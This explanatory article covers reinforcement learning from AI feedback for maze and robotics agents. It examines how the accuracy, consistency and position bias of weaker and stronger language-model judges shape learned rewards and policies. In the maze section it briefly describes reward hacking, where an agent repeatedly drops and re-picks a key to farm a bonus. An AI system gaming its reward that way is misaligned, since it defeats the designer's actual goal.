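# Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback: How a Weaker Language Model's Reliability as a Judge of States Affects Policy Training

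## Learning a reward from a language model's comparisons of states

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a software agent on a language model's judgments. The language model picks the better of two examples of behaviour. A smaller network learns to predict those picks and turns them into numerical rewards, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. RLAIF is best known for training chatbots, but it also suits agents that act in an environment, for example by navigating a maze or controlling a simulated robot. For these agents, the language model compares two situations and picks the one closer to the goal.

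Language models get some of these comparisons wrong, and small, cheap models usually make more errors than large ones. Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, trained agents on comparisons from four models, ranging from GPT-4, then among the most capable available, to Llama-3 8B, which runs on a single graphics card. A wrong comparison affects the agent through the network that assigns scores and then the rule that turns scores into rewards, and these steps can reduce or increase the damage.

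### A maze with a key and a door

An example environment is a grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. The agent starts in one room, the goal is in the other, and the key is somewhere on the agent's side. A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, here the agent's position, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. An *action* is a single move, such as stepping forward or picking something up. The *policy* is the rule, in practice a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be zero.

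Training adjusts the policy so as to make the expected *return* as large as possible. The return is the sum of all rewards in an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues set it to 0.99 for every task. At that value, a reward of 1 after 20 steps adds about 0.82 to the return, and the same reward after 60 steps adds about 0.55, so the agent gets a higher return by taking the shorter route.

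The obvious task reward for this maze is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. This reward is correct but very hard to learn from, because an agent that starts out moving at random will almost never fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal, and it gets no reward until it does. A designer could add bonuses for intermediate steps, but a bonus for picking up the key may teach the agent to drop it and pick it up repeatedly, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

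*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) starts from the observation that an agent finding its first key has no information about what keys do, while a language model has learned from text that they open doors. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues, 2024) later tested a reward learned from a language model's preferences in a maze with a key, a door and a reward of +1 at the goal. The learned reward rose when the agent picked up the key and again when it opened the door. An agent with that reward needed only a fraction of the training steps that a similar agent needed with just the +1 at the goal.

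### Why comparisons, and why a machine makes them

Learning rewards from comparisons began with human judges. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train agents on tasks that people can recognise when done but cannot easily express as a formula, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Having a person give every reward would have taken hundreds or thousands of hours, so they asked people to compare pairs of short video clips, fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on that. In some domains people found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores, and the comparisons were just as useful. Each comparison took three to five seconds, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand of them, or between half an hour and five hours of a person's time.

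Five hours of human labeling is manageable for one experiment, but the work has to be repeated whenever the objective changes. Avoiding this was one reason *Constitutional AI* (2022) used AI feedback. In that work, which introduced the term RLAIF, the AI company Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of written principles and no human labels for harms. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) then compared AI and human labels directly. Human evaluators preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those from an untreated baseline 71% of the time, against 73% for a policy trained on human labels. The difference was not statistically significant. The paper estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this lower cost opened such experiments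 to people who could not previously afford them.

Klissarov and colleagues compared pairwise preferences with three other ways to get a reward from a language model: having it state the reward as a number, having it write a reward function as code, and measuring how similar its internal representations were to a description of the goal. Only preferences between observations gave useful rewards in all four of their domains, although plain numbers did nearly as well on easy web tasks. Which method is best remains an open question. In *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ask for absolute ratings of whole stretches of behaviour and report better results than earlier methods that took rewards from vision-language models.

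### Judging a state and judging an answer

Most of what people know about AI feedback comes from chatbots, and not all of it applies to mazes and robots. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that in a chatbot the prompt is the state and the complete response is the action. Many methods treat prompts as independent, so each response earns one score and has no effect on the next prompt. In a maze, an agent collects rewards at every step, and its actions determine which states it reaches next. Standing beside a key is valuable only because of what the agent can do from there.

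The standard of correctness also differs. Rankings of summaries are checked against human preferences, and human annotators agreed with one another on only 73 to 77% of pairs in the dataset that Lee and colleagues used. In a maze, a ranking of two states is either right or wrong, because one can work out which state is closer to the goal.

Unlike a chatbot's policy, which is itself a language model, the maze policy is a small network that reads no text, and the language model never chooses actions. This division of labour is reasonable because evaluating a situation is often easier than knowing what to do in it. When Klissarov and colleagues had GPT-4o choose actions directly, it did poorly in most of their environments, while smaller open models produced good rewards there.

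### From state pairs to a policy

Lin and colleagues' procedure has four steps. The *judge* is the language model that compares two states, and a *ranking* is its answer on one pair.

Lin and colleagues randomly sample pairs of consecutive states from the environment, with a single action separating the two states in each pair. This is easy in a simulator but not with a physical robot, which can't be placed in arbitrary situations, and they acknowledge this as a limitation. Consecutive states also differ very little. Christiano and colleagues had found that clips of one or two seconds were considerably more helpful to their human judges than single states.

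**Ranking.** The judge receives a text description of both states. The prompt follows a four-part layout from Lee and colleagues. For Inverted Pendulum, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the parts are these:

- a preamble, which describes the cart, the pole, the possible pushes and the goal;
- a worked example, in which the pole first leans left by 0.1 radians and then stands vertical, with a model answer that gives the reason (the pole is now balanced) and concludes with yes;
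- the pair to judge, for instance a pole that leans right by 0.6 radians while moving left, and then leans right by 0.1 radians while moving right;
- a closing question, which asks whether the transition from the first state to the second is a good one.

The answer should follow the example by giving a sentence of reasoning and then yes or no, where yes ranks the second state higher. (Lin and colleagues write at one point that yes favours the first state, but their own example only makes sense if it favours the second.) The pair in the third part is harder to judge than it looks, because the pole is much nearer to upright than before but now seems to be moving away again. The text does not give the pole's speed, so the judge has less information than the policy network.

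A comparison with only two possible answers also forces the judge to pick one state even when neither is better. *Motif*, by Klissarov and colleagues, had a language model compare short text messages from the video game NetHack and allowed a third answer when neither message was better.

**Training the score model.** A network called the *score model* learns to give every state a number, so that states the judge prefers get higher numbers. The link between scores and rankings is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. For two states a and b,

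P(b preferred to a) = sigmoid(score(b) − score(a)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The probability that the judge prefers b depends only on how far b's score exceeds a's. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when b leads by 1, and 95% when b leads by 3. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who wins. Adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so rankings can determine only the differences between scores, as Liu and colleagues point out.

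Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss. Write y = 1 if the judge ranked b higher and y = 0 if it ranked a higher:

loss = −average of [ y · log P(b preferred to a) + (1 − y) · log P(a preferred to b) ]

The loss on each pair is larger when the score model gave a lower probability to the judge's actual answer. Suppose the judge preferred state b to state a. The loss is 0.31 if b's score is already 1 higher than a's, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.31 if b's score is 1 lower. Gradient descent reduces this loss by pushing b's score up and a's down.

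Each ranking covers a single step, but together the rankings order the whole route. If the judge prefers approaching the key to wandering off, holding the key to standing beside it, and an open door to a closed one, the scores have to increase along the route. The network also scores states that were not in any pair.

The loss does not include the true distance to the goal, so a wrong ranking affects the scores as much as a correct one. Christiano and colleagues partly accounted for their human judges' mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that any answer was random, but the loss that Lin and colleagues use has no term for this.

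Once the judge has finished comparing states, the scores supply the reward for training the policy, either directly or as the change in score from one state to the next. The policy learns through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced. PPO alternates between running the current policy to gather experience and making several passes over that experience to update the policy. The updates raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of those that turned out worse. PPO's objective offers no further gain for moving an action's probability more than a set fraction (commonly 20%) from its value before the update, which discourages sudden large changes in behaviour.

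### The test environments

Lin and colleagues used three mazes, which they call grid worlds, and three tasks from MuJoCo, a physics simulator for robotics.

| Environment | Task | State pairs for the judge | Correct rankings available |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLock | Walk to the goal | 2,500 | Yes |
| Lock | Fetch a key, open one door, reach the goal | 3,500 | Yes |
| MultiLock | The same with two locked doors and their keys | 6,000 | Yes |
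| Inverted Pendulum | Push a cart so that its pole stays upright | 1,000 | No |
| Reacher | Move a jointed arm until its tip meets a target | 1,000 | No |
| Hopper | Make a one-legged robot move forward without falling | 1,000 | No |

In the grid worlds, the agent, the goal and the keys start in new positions every episode, so the policy cannot memorise a route. The task reward is 0 for failure and otherwise 1 − 0.99·n/n_max, where n is the number of steps the agent took and n_max is the number allowed. An agent that succeeds in half the allowed steps earns about 0.5. The MuJoCo tasks have no reference ranking to check the judge against, so only the trained policy's performance shows whether the judge's rankings were useful.

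*Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by largely the same group, extends the procedure to teams. The judge ranks each pair of states from the point of view of one agent at a time. In Two-Switch, two agents must trigger two switches to open a door. In Victim-Rubble, one agent clears rubble so that the other can reach and heal victims. In Pistonball, five pistons pass a ball from right to left.

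### Why anyone uses a weaker judge

GPT-4 ranked 98% of the pairs in Lock correctly, while Llama-3 8B ranked 54% correctly. The main reason to use a weaker judge despite its lower accuracy is the number of queries. MultiLock needs 6,000 rankings if the judge sees each pair once, and 60,000 if it sees each pair ten times to measure how consistent its answers are. For each ranking, the judge also generates a line of reasoning before it answers yes or no. Lee and colleagues note that large models are expensive to run and unavailable to many people, and Lin and colleagues make a similar point about settings with limited computing resources.

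But Lee and colleagues also point out that the judge labels the data once, before reinforcement learning begins, so even a very large judge need not be prohibitively expensive. That seems right for a single pass over a few thousand pairs. In Two-Switch, Lin and colleagues trained policies for 250,000 steps using 4,400 ranked pairs, and anyone who can pay for a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) has little reason to choose a cheaper one for that many pairs.

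The reply is weaker when the judge is needed throughout training. As a policy improves, it will reach states unlike those in the original sample, so the score model may need new rankings. Some designs drop the score model and query the language model for every reward during training. When Lee and colleagues tried this with text, they switched to the smallest judge in their model family to reduce computation.

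A large model can also be a weaker judge if it is quantised, meaning that its weights are stored at much lower precision. In their work on teams, Lin and colleagues used a quantised version of Llama-3.1 70B, which was faster and more accessible than the full model but made more ranking errors.

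## How reliably smaller and larger models rank states

Predicting how a weak judge's rankings will affect training requires knowing what kind of errors it makes, as well as how often it makes them. A judge that ranks 40% of pairs wrongly may be close to guessing, so that it often changes its answer when asked the same question again (*random error*). Or it may misread the task and give the same wrong answers every time (*systematic error*). Rewards that shrink when the judge is unsure can respond only to random errors, because systematic errors don't show up as changing answers.

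### Four measures of reliability

*Ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the judge agrees with a known correct ranking or, for text, usually with human labels.

*Consistency under repetition* is how often the judge gives the same answer when it receives the same pair of states again. A judge can be consistent and still rank the states wrongly. Lin and colleagues use a related measure for single pairs, the judge's *confidence* in a state, which is the share of repeated queries in which the judge favours that state. If seven of ten answers favour state b, the confidence in b is 0.7. Consistency also depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At temperature 0 the model almost always picks the most probable next word, so even a judge that understands nothing about the task will mostly repeat itself. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026),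 in *Reliability without Validity*, cite earlier studies in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

*Consistency under swapping* is how often the judge picks the same option after the two options swap places. Low consistency is often due to *position bias*, a preference for whichever option comes first or second. Repeating the question in the same order cannot reveal this bias. With Lin and colleagues' yes-or-no prompt, a judge that said yes to every step would be perfectly consistent under repetition but would contradict itself on every swapped pair. Its accuracy would be about 50% if half of the sampled steps were progress.

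*Agreement between judges* compares two models' answers to the same questions. One common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges that agree on 85% of pairs, where chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.7. For rankings of more than two items, Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that the judges order the same way minus the share they order differently. Both statistics have a maximum of 1, which means perfect agreement. Neither measures whether the judges are right, since two models can make the same mistake.

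Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on text, and some did very well on one measure and badly on another. They showed each pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts for the answer shown first, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the worst possible value. The accuracy figures below come from JudgeBench, which has 350 items, each with one objectively correct answer.

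| Judge | Does well on | Does badly on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Repetition (reliability above 0.95) | Swapping (position bias 0.192, the largest of all 21) and accuracy (64.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Repetition (above 0.95) | Swapping (position bias 0.125) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Swapping (position bias 0.013) | Accuracy (69.6%) |

### Accuracy in the mazes

In a 2024 study, Lin and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of consecutive states from each maze and compared every judge's rankings with the correct ones.

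| Judge | NoLock | Lock | MultiLock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 69% | 54% | 58% |
| Mixtral | 76% | 65% | 60% |
| Llama-3 70B | 93% | 89% | 90% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 98% | 99% |

With 1,000 pairs, chance can move a score between 50 and 60% by about three points in either direction. Chance could therefore explain the two-point gap between Llama-3 8B and Mixtral in MultiLock, but Llama-3 70B scores at least 17 points higher than both in every maze.

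Locked doors reduce the smaller judge's accuracy far more than the larger one's. Llama-3 8B loses 15 points between NoLock and Lock, and GPT-4 loses two. This is probably because in NoLock the judge only has to determine whether the agent moved nearer to the goal. In Lock the right step may lead away from the goal and towards the key, so the judge has to track what the agent still needs. In every case, the score models that Lin and colleagues trained on these rankings were at least as accurate as the rankings.

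### The missing consistency figures

All of these numbers are accuracies. Lin and colleagues chose Mixtral for their experiment with repeated queries because they had observed that it "has the highest inconsistency in ranking states". Llama-3 8B is less accurate than Mixtral in all three mazes, so the least accurate judge was apparently not the least consistent. The paper gives no consistency figures, so readers can't check the observation about Mixtral or see how large the difference was.

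The remark is surprising because purely random errors would produce the opposite order. Suppose a judge is right with probability q each time it sees a certain pair. It gives the same answer twice if it is right both times or wrong both times, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If q, the probability of ranking a pair correctly, were the same for every pair, Llama-3 8B's accuracy of 54% in Lock would mean a consistency of 50.3%, and Mixtral's 65% would mean 54.5%.

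Real judges find some pairs easier than others, which raises their consistency above those values. But on any pair that the judge gets right at least half the time, its chance of repeating an answer is no greater than q, its chance of being right. At q = 0.7, the chance of repeating an answer is 0.58. So a judge whose consistency exceeds its accuracy must be wrong more often than right on some pairs, and those errors are systematic. Mixtral's consistency in Lock must be at least 54.5%. If Llama-3 8B was more consistent than that, its consistency exceeded its 54% accuracy, and some of its errors were systematic.

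This is only a hint, because the margin is half a percentage point, well within the sampling error. Lin and colleagues also do not say that their remark applies to Lock in particular, and they may have used "inconsistency" loosely. But they treat inconsistent rankings as an approximation of wrong rankings. If the hint is right, that approximation would be worst for their weakest judge, which would give some of its wrong answers with high confidence.

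### GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on robot movements

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also compares a small and a large judge, using MetaWorld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. Each judge reads two ten-step stretches of movement, written as coordinates of the gripper, the object and the target. It names the better one, or answers 0 if it is unsure or sees no significant difference. The pairs come from the agent's attempts, and the judge labels new ones as the policy trains.

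Tu and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy against a "scripted teacher", a program that adds up the task reward in each of the two stretches and picks the one with the higher total. With one query per pair, GPT-4o-mini's choice matched the program's on 60 to 66% of pairs, depending on the task. That is about as accurate as Mixtral was in the locked mazes, but the program's choice is a less reliable reference than the correct answer in a maze. Early in training, both attempts often fail. In one example, the first arm drifts upwards, away from the button, and the second moves back and to the left. The program still picks a winner, even though a person might see no reason to prefer either.

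The same experiments give a rough measure of order consistency on states. Tu and colleagues asked the judge every question twice, swapping the two movements the second time, and kept a pair only if both answers picked the same movement. GPT-4o-mini failed this test on 34 to 38% of pairs across four tasks. Some of those failures were answers of 0, so the order changed its choice on somewhat fewer pairs.

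Tu and colleagues then repeated one task, Drawer Open, with GPT-4o. The larger model's labels agreed with the scripted teacher clearly more often, and the policy trained on them performed better. GPT-4o also labeled more pairs as equal, which the researchers interpret as the model cautiously avoiding arbitrary choices between similar movements.

It is hard to say how much of this gain comes from better judgment, because the two judges did not label the same pairs. Each judge's labels shaped a policy, which then produced the next pairs to label. Tu and colleagues observe that a better policy makes more varied attempts, which are easier to tell apart, so a small advantage in accuracy can grow. Leaving the hardest pairs unranked may also have raised GPT-4o's accuracy. The comparison covers only one task.

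GPT-4o cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini for the same amount of text, and Tu and colleagues conclude that the cheaper model is the better value. But a full training run with GPT-4o-mini cost them about $2.19, so the same run at 20 times the price would cost about $44.

### Repeating the question

The repetition measurements in this subsection, which date from 2026 and concern text, give little support to the idea that smaller models are less consistent. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* had 12 models judge complete datasets five times at temperature 0, with three different prompts. The lowest agreement between runs for any combination was 95.54%, and smaller models such as Gemma2 9B were more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct.

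Norman and colleagues, also working at temperature 0, found the same pattern in Qwen 3 8B, one of their smallest judges. Its repetition score was above 0.95, but it chose the wrong answer on more than a third of JudgeBench and disagreed with the human label on 19% of the pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts compared. It changed its verdict so rarely that most of its errors must recur.

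Higher temperatures bring out more variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two judges the same 29 questions repeatedly at temperature 1, and on average about one verdict in seven changed. On many questions the judges never changed their verdict, while on others their verdicts were close to random. An uncertainty-aware reward needs this unevenness to identify doubtful pairs, but it helps only if those are also the pairs that the judge gets wrong.

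In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better on the surface is worse. To cancel position bias, they scored each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of pairs, worse than guessing, and 72% of the judges scored below chance. On an easy set, the same judges reached a median accuracy of 89%. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on the adversarial pairs, so the judges seem to have favored longer answers. Random errors cannot push accuracy below 50%, so asking such a judge again would mostly produce the same mistake.

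Missing knowledge did not fully explain the judges' errors. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer, and the classifier picked the right answer 84.6% of the time. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, it was still right 68.6% of the time.

Surface features of a state can mislead a judge, just as the length of a written answer can. Lin and colleagues suspect this happened in Hopper, where they told the judge to compare the robot's speed in the two states. They think Mixtral and Llama-3 8B came to favour moving ever faster, although the task was to move forward without falling. They did not test this explanation, and Hopper has no correct rankings to test it against.

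### Swapping the options

Small models are among the least consistent judges when the order of the answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three models compare 1,120 pairs of text answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite contradicted itself on 25.3% of the pairs, Qwen-3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. A judge that picked answers at random would contradict itself on only about half of the pairs, so Llama3-8B must often have chosen an answer by its position. The weakest judge in the mazes is a model of the same family and size. If it also tends towards one answer when it ranks states, some of its errors there are systematic, which would fit the remark about Mixtral, but results on text alone can't establish this.

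Within a model family, the larger model is often more consistent, but not always. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had smaller and larger models from three families compare school texts by how easy they are to understand, and student essays by quality. The table shows the share of text pairs for which each model picked the same text in both orders.

| Smaller and larger judge | School texts | Student essays |
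|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini | 78% and 80% | 79% and 73% |
| Ministral 3B and 14B | 79% and 84% | 78% and 83% |
| Gemma 3 4B and 12B | 22% and 76% | 34% and 84% |

When Gemma 3 4B gave conflicting verdicts on the same pair of texts, it almost always chose whichever text came first. But when Brocai and Becker combined all its verdicts into one ranking of the school texts, that ranking matched the human one about as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). The position bias mostly affected pairs of similar texts, and the model judged enough of the very different pairs correctly to put the texts roughly in order.

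The other judges were also less consistent on harder pairs. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 96% of the school-text pairs that humans had rated furthest apart, and on 66% of the closest pairs. Across 12 combinations of judge and dataset, consistency on the far pairs had a correlation of 0.90 with how closely a judge's overall ranking matched the human one, compared with 0.25 for consistency on the close pairs. Brocai and Becker conclude that contradictions on close pairs matter little and that an overall consistency figure makes judges look worse than they are.

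That conclusion may not carry over to the mazes. Lin and colleagues' pairs are always one action apart, so many of them are close pairs in this sense, and the dataset has no far pairs from which to recover the overall order. But a single action can separate two states and still be an obvious improvement, as picking up a key may be. Brocai and Becker also expect their effect to matter less where an objective standard exists and the options are well separated. A maze has an objective standard, but its consecutive states are not always well separated.

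Among recent large models, position bias ranges from negligible to noticeable. In Norman and colleagues' tests, which included models released up to March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 and GPT-5.4 0.083. GPT-5.4 was more biased than the smaller GPT-5.4-mini (0.013), but Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.002) was less biased than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.125). Accuracy followed capability more closely. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the correct answer 96.4% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, GPT-5.4 81.2% and GPT-5.4-mini 69.6%. On MT-Bench, which compares judges' choices with human preferences, all 21 judges scored between 79 and 85%. JudgeBench is probably the better guide for mazes, and the choice of model makes a large difference on it.

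A model's position bias can also vary widely between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a modest position bias of 0.041 on chatbot answers in Norman and colleagues' tests. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used text summaries, swapping the order exposed a bias in 908 of Haiku's comparisons. Haiku had favoured the second position in 794 of them and the first in one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed a bias in only 142 comparisons, split more evenly between the positions. A low bias on chatbot answers therefore doesn't guarantee a low bias on summaries, let alone on descriptions of a maze.

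A judge that passes the swap test may still follow the wrong cue. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"*, Qian (2026) used GLM-5.3-Flash to compare short Chinese essays, and it gave the same verdict in both orders on 79.5 to 83.3% of pairs. The judge had earlier answered all 16 test questions with known answers correctly. But it picked the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs where its verdict stayed the same, and a model trained on its verdicts began to write far too little. This is a small study by a single author, and its judge leaned the opposite way from those of Mukherjee and Sitaram, but swapping fails to remove the error in both cases.

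Judges can also contradict themselves when the form of the question changes. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models score text answers one at a time and also compare them in pairs. The scores and comparisons agreed 54.2% of the time for Qwen3-8B, 53.8% for Qwen2.5-72B and 52.9% for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Larger models were no more consistent, but training helped, with an 8-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues had trained specifically as a judge reaching 65.5%. Results from pairwise rankings may therefore not carry over well to methods that ask a model for ratings, such as the one by Luu and colleagues.

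### Agreement between strong judges

Two highly accurate judges must agree on most pairs. In Lock, GPT-4 was wrong on 2% of pairs and Llama-3 70B on 11%, so if they ranked the same pairs, they disagreed on at most 13%. Such agreement isn't guaranteed when models judge text, because two strong models may value different things in an answer.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, used GPT-4.1 to rank four chatbot answers to each prompt and compared its rankings with those of other models. Kendall's tau was 0.48 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.51 with Claude Haiku 4.5. If there were no ties, GPT-4.1 and each of these models ordered about three quarters of all pairs the same way, compared with half by chance. On the simpler task of picking the better of two answers or declaring a tie, GPT-4.1's Cohen's kappa was 0.77 with a Gemini model (the main text and the appendix name different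 versions) and 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 4.

Most of the disagreement seems to be about answers of similar quality. Hahm and colleagues looked separately at cases that mattered for their experiment, in which GPT-4.1 had ranked one particular kind of answer first and another last. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with GPT-4.1 in 99.8% of these cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in 99.4%.

*AgentLens* (2026) comes somewhat closer to judging states, because its judges review whole working sessions of coding agents, programs that write and run software on their own. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same sessions, in which agents built on those two models competed. Changing the judge moved the average score by about 4% of the scale's full range, and both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average. Swapping the order of the agents also had little effect on the averages. However, borderline verdicts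 depended on the judge. That hardly matters for deciding which agent is better overall, but a score model learns from every ranking, including the borderline ones.

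## How inconsistent rankings change the learned scores

The score model has to fit all of a judge's answers with one number per state, so it cannot agree with every answer when they contradict each other. If the judge ranks states a and b ten times and favours b seven times, the model learns a compromise determined by the seven-to-three split.

### The score difference for a pair ranked several times

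Each of the seven answers for b adds −ln P(b preferred to a) to the loss, and each of the three answers for a adds −ln P(a preferred to b), where ln is the natural logarithm. Write c for the judge's confidence in b, here 0.7, and d for score(b) − score(a). The average loss over the ten answers is then

loss on the pair = −[ c · ln sigmoid(d) + (1 − c) · ln sigmoid(−d) ]

Lin and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that training on every repeated answer with the ordinary loss is the same as training on each pair once, with each of the two possible rankings weighted by the judge's confidence in it.

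They prove in Theorem 1 that the scores of the two states converge as c approaches 0.5, where the judge favors neither state. In the proof, p is the probability that the score model gives to b. At c = 0.5, the loss on the pair is −½ · ln(p(1 − p)). Its minimum is ln 2, or about 0.69, which it reaches only at p = ½, where the two scores are equal.

The calculation extends to any other confidence, a step that Lin and colleagues leave out. The slope of the loss with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − c. While the model's probability for b is below c, a larger d reduces the loss, and once it is above c, a smaller d does. The loss is therefore smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

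d = ln(c / (1 − c))

This quantity is the log-odds of c. The textbook *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same behaviour for human labels, where training adjusts the model's win probabilities until they match the win rates in the data.

| Confidence c | Best score difference d | Loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.33 |
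| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.06 |
| 1 | no finite value | approaches 0 |

The remaining loss comes from the judge's disagreement with itself, so no score model can remove it.

Lin and colleagues call the score difference "proportional to the confidence", which is only loosely true. Raising the confidence c from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to the difference, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40. A judge that occasionally reverses its ranking therefore produces much smaller differences than one that almost never does.

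The c in these formulas is also the observed split, which may differ from the judge's underlying tendency. Lin and colleagues asked Mixtral five times per pair, and five answers can't split evenly. A judge that guessed every time would split 3–2 on about 62% of pairs, 4–1 on 31%, and 5–0 on the remaining 6%. Its scores would never be equal within a pair, although the errors would go in both directions.

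### An old loss with new data

None of this requires a new loss function. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, human raters could call two clips equally good, and the training data then recorded half a preference for each. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues did the same for video games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) used the same loss function with a language model judging whole attempts at a task. Such fractional labels are called *soft labels*. According to *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), they can come from a vote among several raters or from an AI model's scores.

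If a researcher asks the judge to compare each pair ten times and trains on all ten answers, the learned scores differ less for pairs the judge ranks inconsistently. This requires no change to the training code. Keeping only the majority answer loses this information, because a 6–4 split and a 10–0 split then produce the same label. Whichever reward the researcher later builds, it starts from the same learned scores, so any advantage of one reward over another has to come from how it is built.

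### Why unanimous answers have no best difference

When every answer favours b, the loss on the pair is ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ), which is 0.049 at d = 3, 0.0067 at d = 5 and 0.00005 at d = 10. The loss keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d minimises it. When the answers are almost unanimous, the log-odds are still very sensitive to small changes in c. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends comparing items of fairly similar quality for this reason. Consecutive states in a maze are usually similar enough, but a good judge can still be unanimous about them.

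In practice the scores stay finite because training ends. At d = 5 the slope of the loss has a magnitude of only about 0.007, so the difference grows slowly from there. In the maze experiments, Lin and colleagues stopped after 120 to 250 passes over the data, with a very small learning rate towards the end. The network also has to fit thousands of other pairs with the same weights. If all the rankings are compatible with a single order, as GPT-4's nearly were, the scale of the scores depends largely on when training stops. With a weaker judge, contradictory answers limit the differences between scores.

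Lin and colleagues list no penalty on large scores among the settings for their score models. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, adjusting the penalty to keep the loss on unseen data between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. Ibarz and colleagues, who also had only a few thousand pairs, penalised large outputs and added noise to the inputs.

The 10% chance of a random answer that Christiano and colleagues assumed keeps the predicted probability between 5% and 95%, however far apart the scores are. When the answers are unanimous, there is still no finite best score difference, but the loss from one wrong answer can't exceed about 3. In the ordinary loss, the loss from a wrong answer keeps growing with the score difference, so a single mistake can greatly reduce a difference that many correct rankings support. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some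 errors at a constant rate, even on easy comparisons. A language model that misreads state descriptions may do the same.

Limiting the scores to a fixed range did not help. In *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback*, a workshop version of their paper, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024) used Llama-3 70B's rankings and limited the scores with a tanh function, trying six ranges. In Lock, all six led to worse policies than unlimited scores did, and in MultiLock even wide ranges brought no improvement. They suspect that the restriction makes the scores harder to learn.

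### One answer per pair

Most of Lin and colleagues' experiments use a single query per pair, so c is always 0 or 1. The data then contain no measure of uncertainty about any particular pair, and a guess counts as much as a well-founded answer. Errors can average out only across different pairs that the network treats as similar.

Suppose the data include ten steps towards the key that differ only in where the goal is, and the judge ranks eight of them correctly. If the network gives all ten steps about the same score difference, that difference settles near 1.39, as it would for one pair with a confidence of 0.8. The two wrong answers shrink the difference but do not reverse it. If a flexible network trains for long enough, however, it can memorise the two exceptions, and the correct answers then no longer offset the wrong ones.

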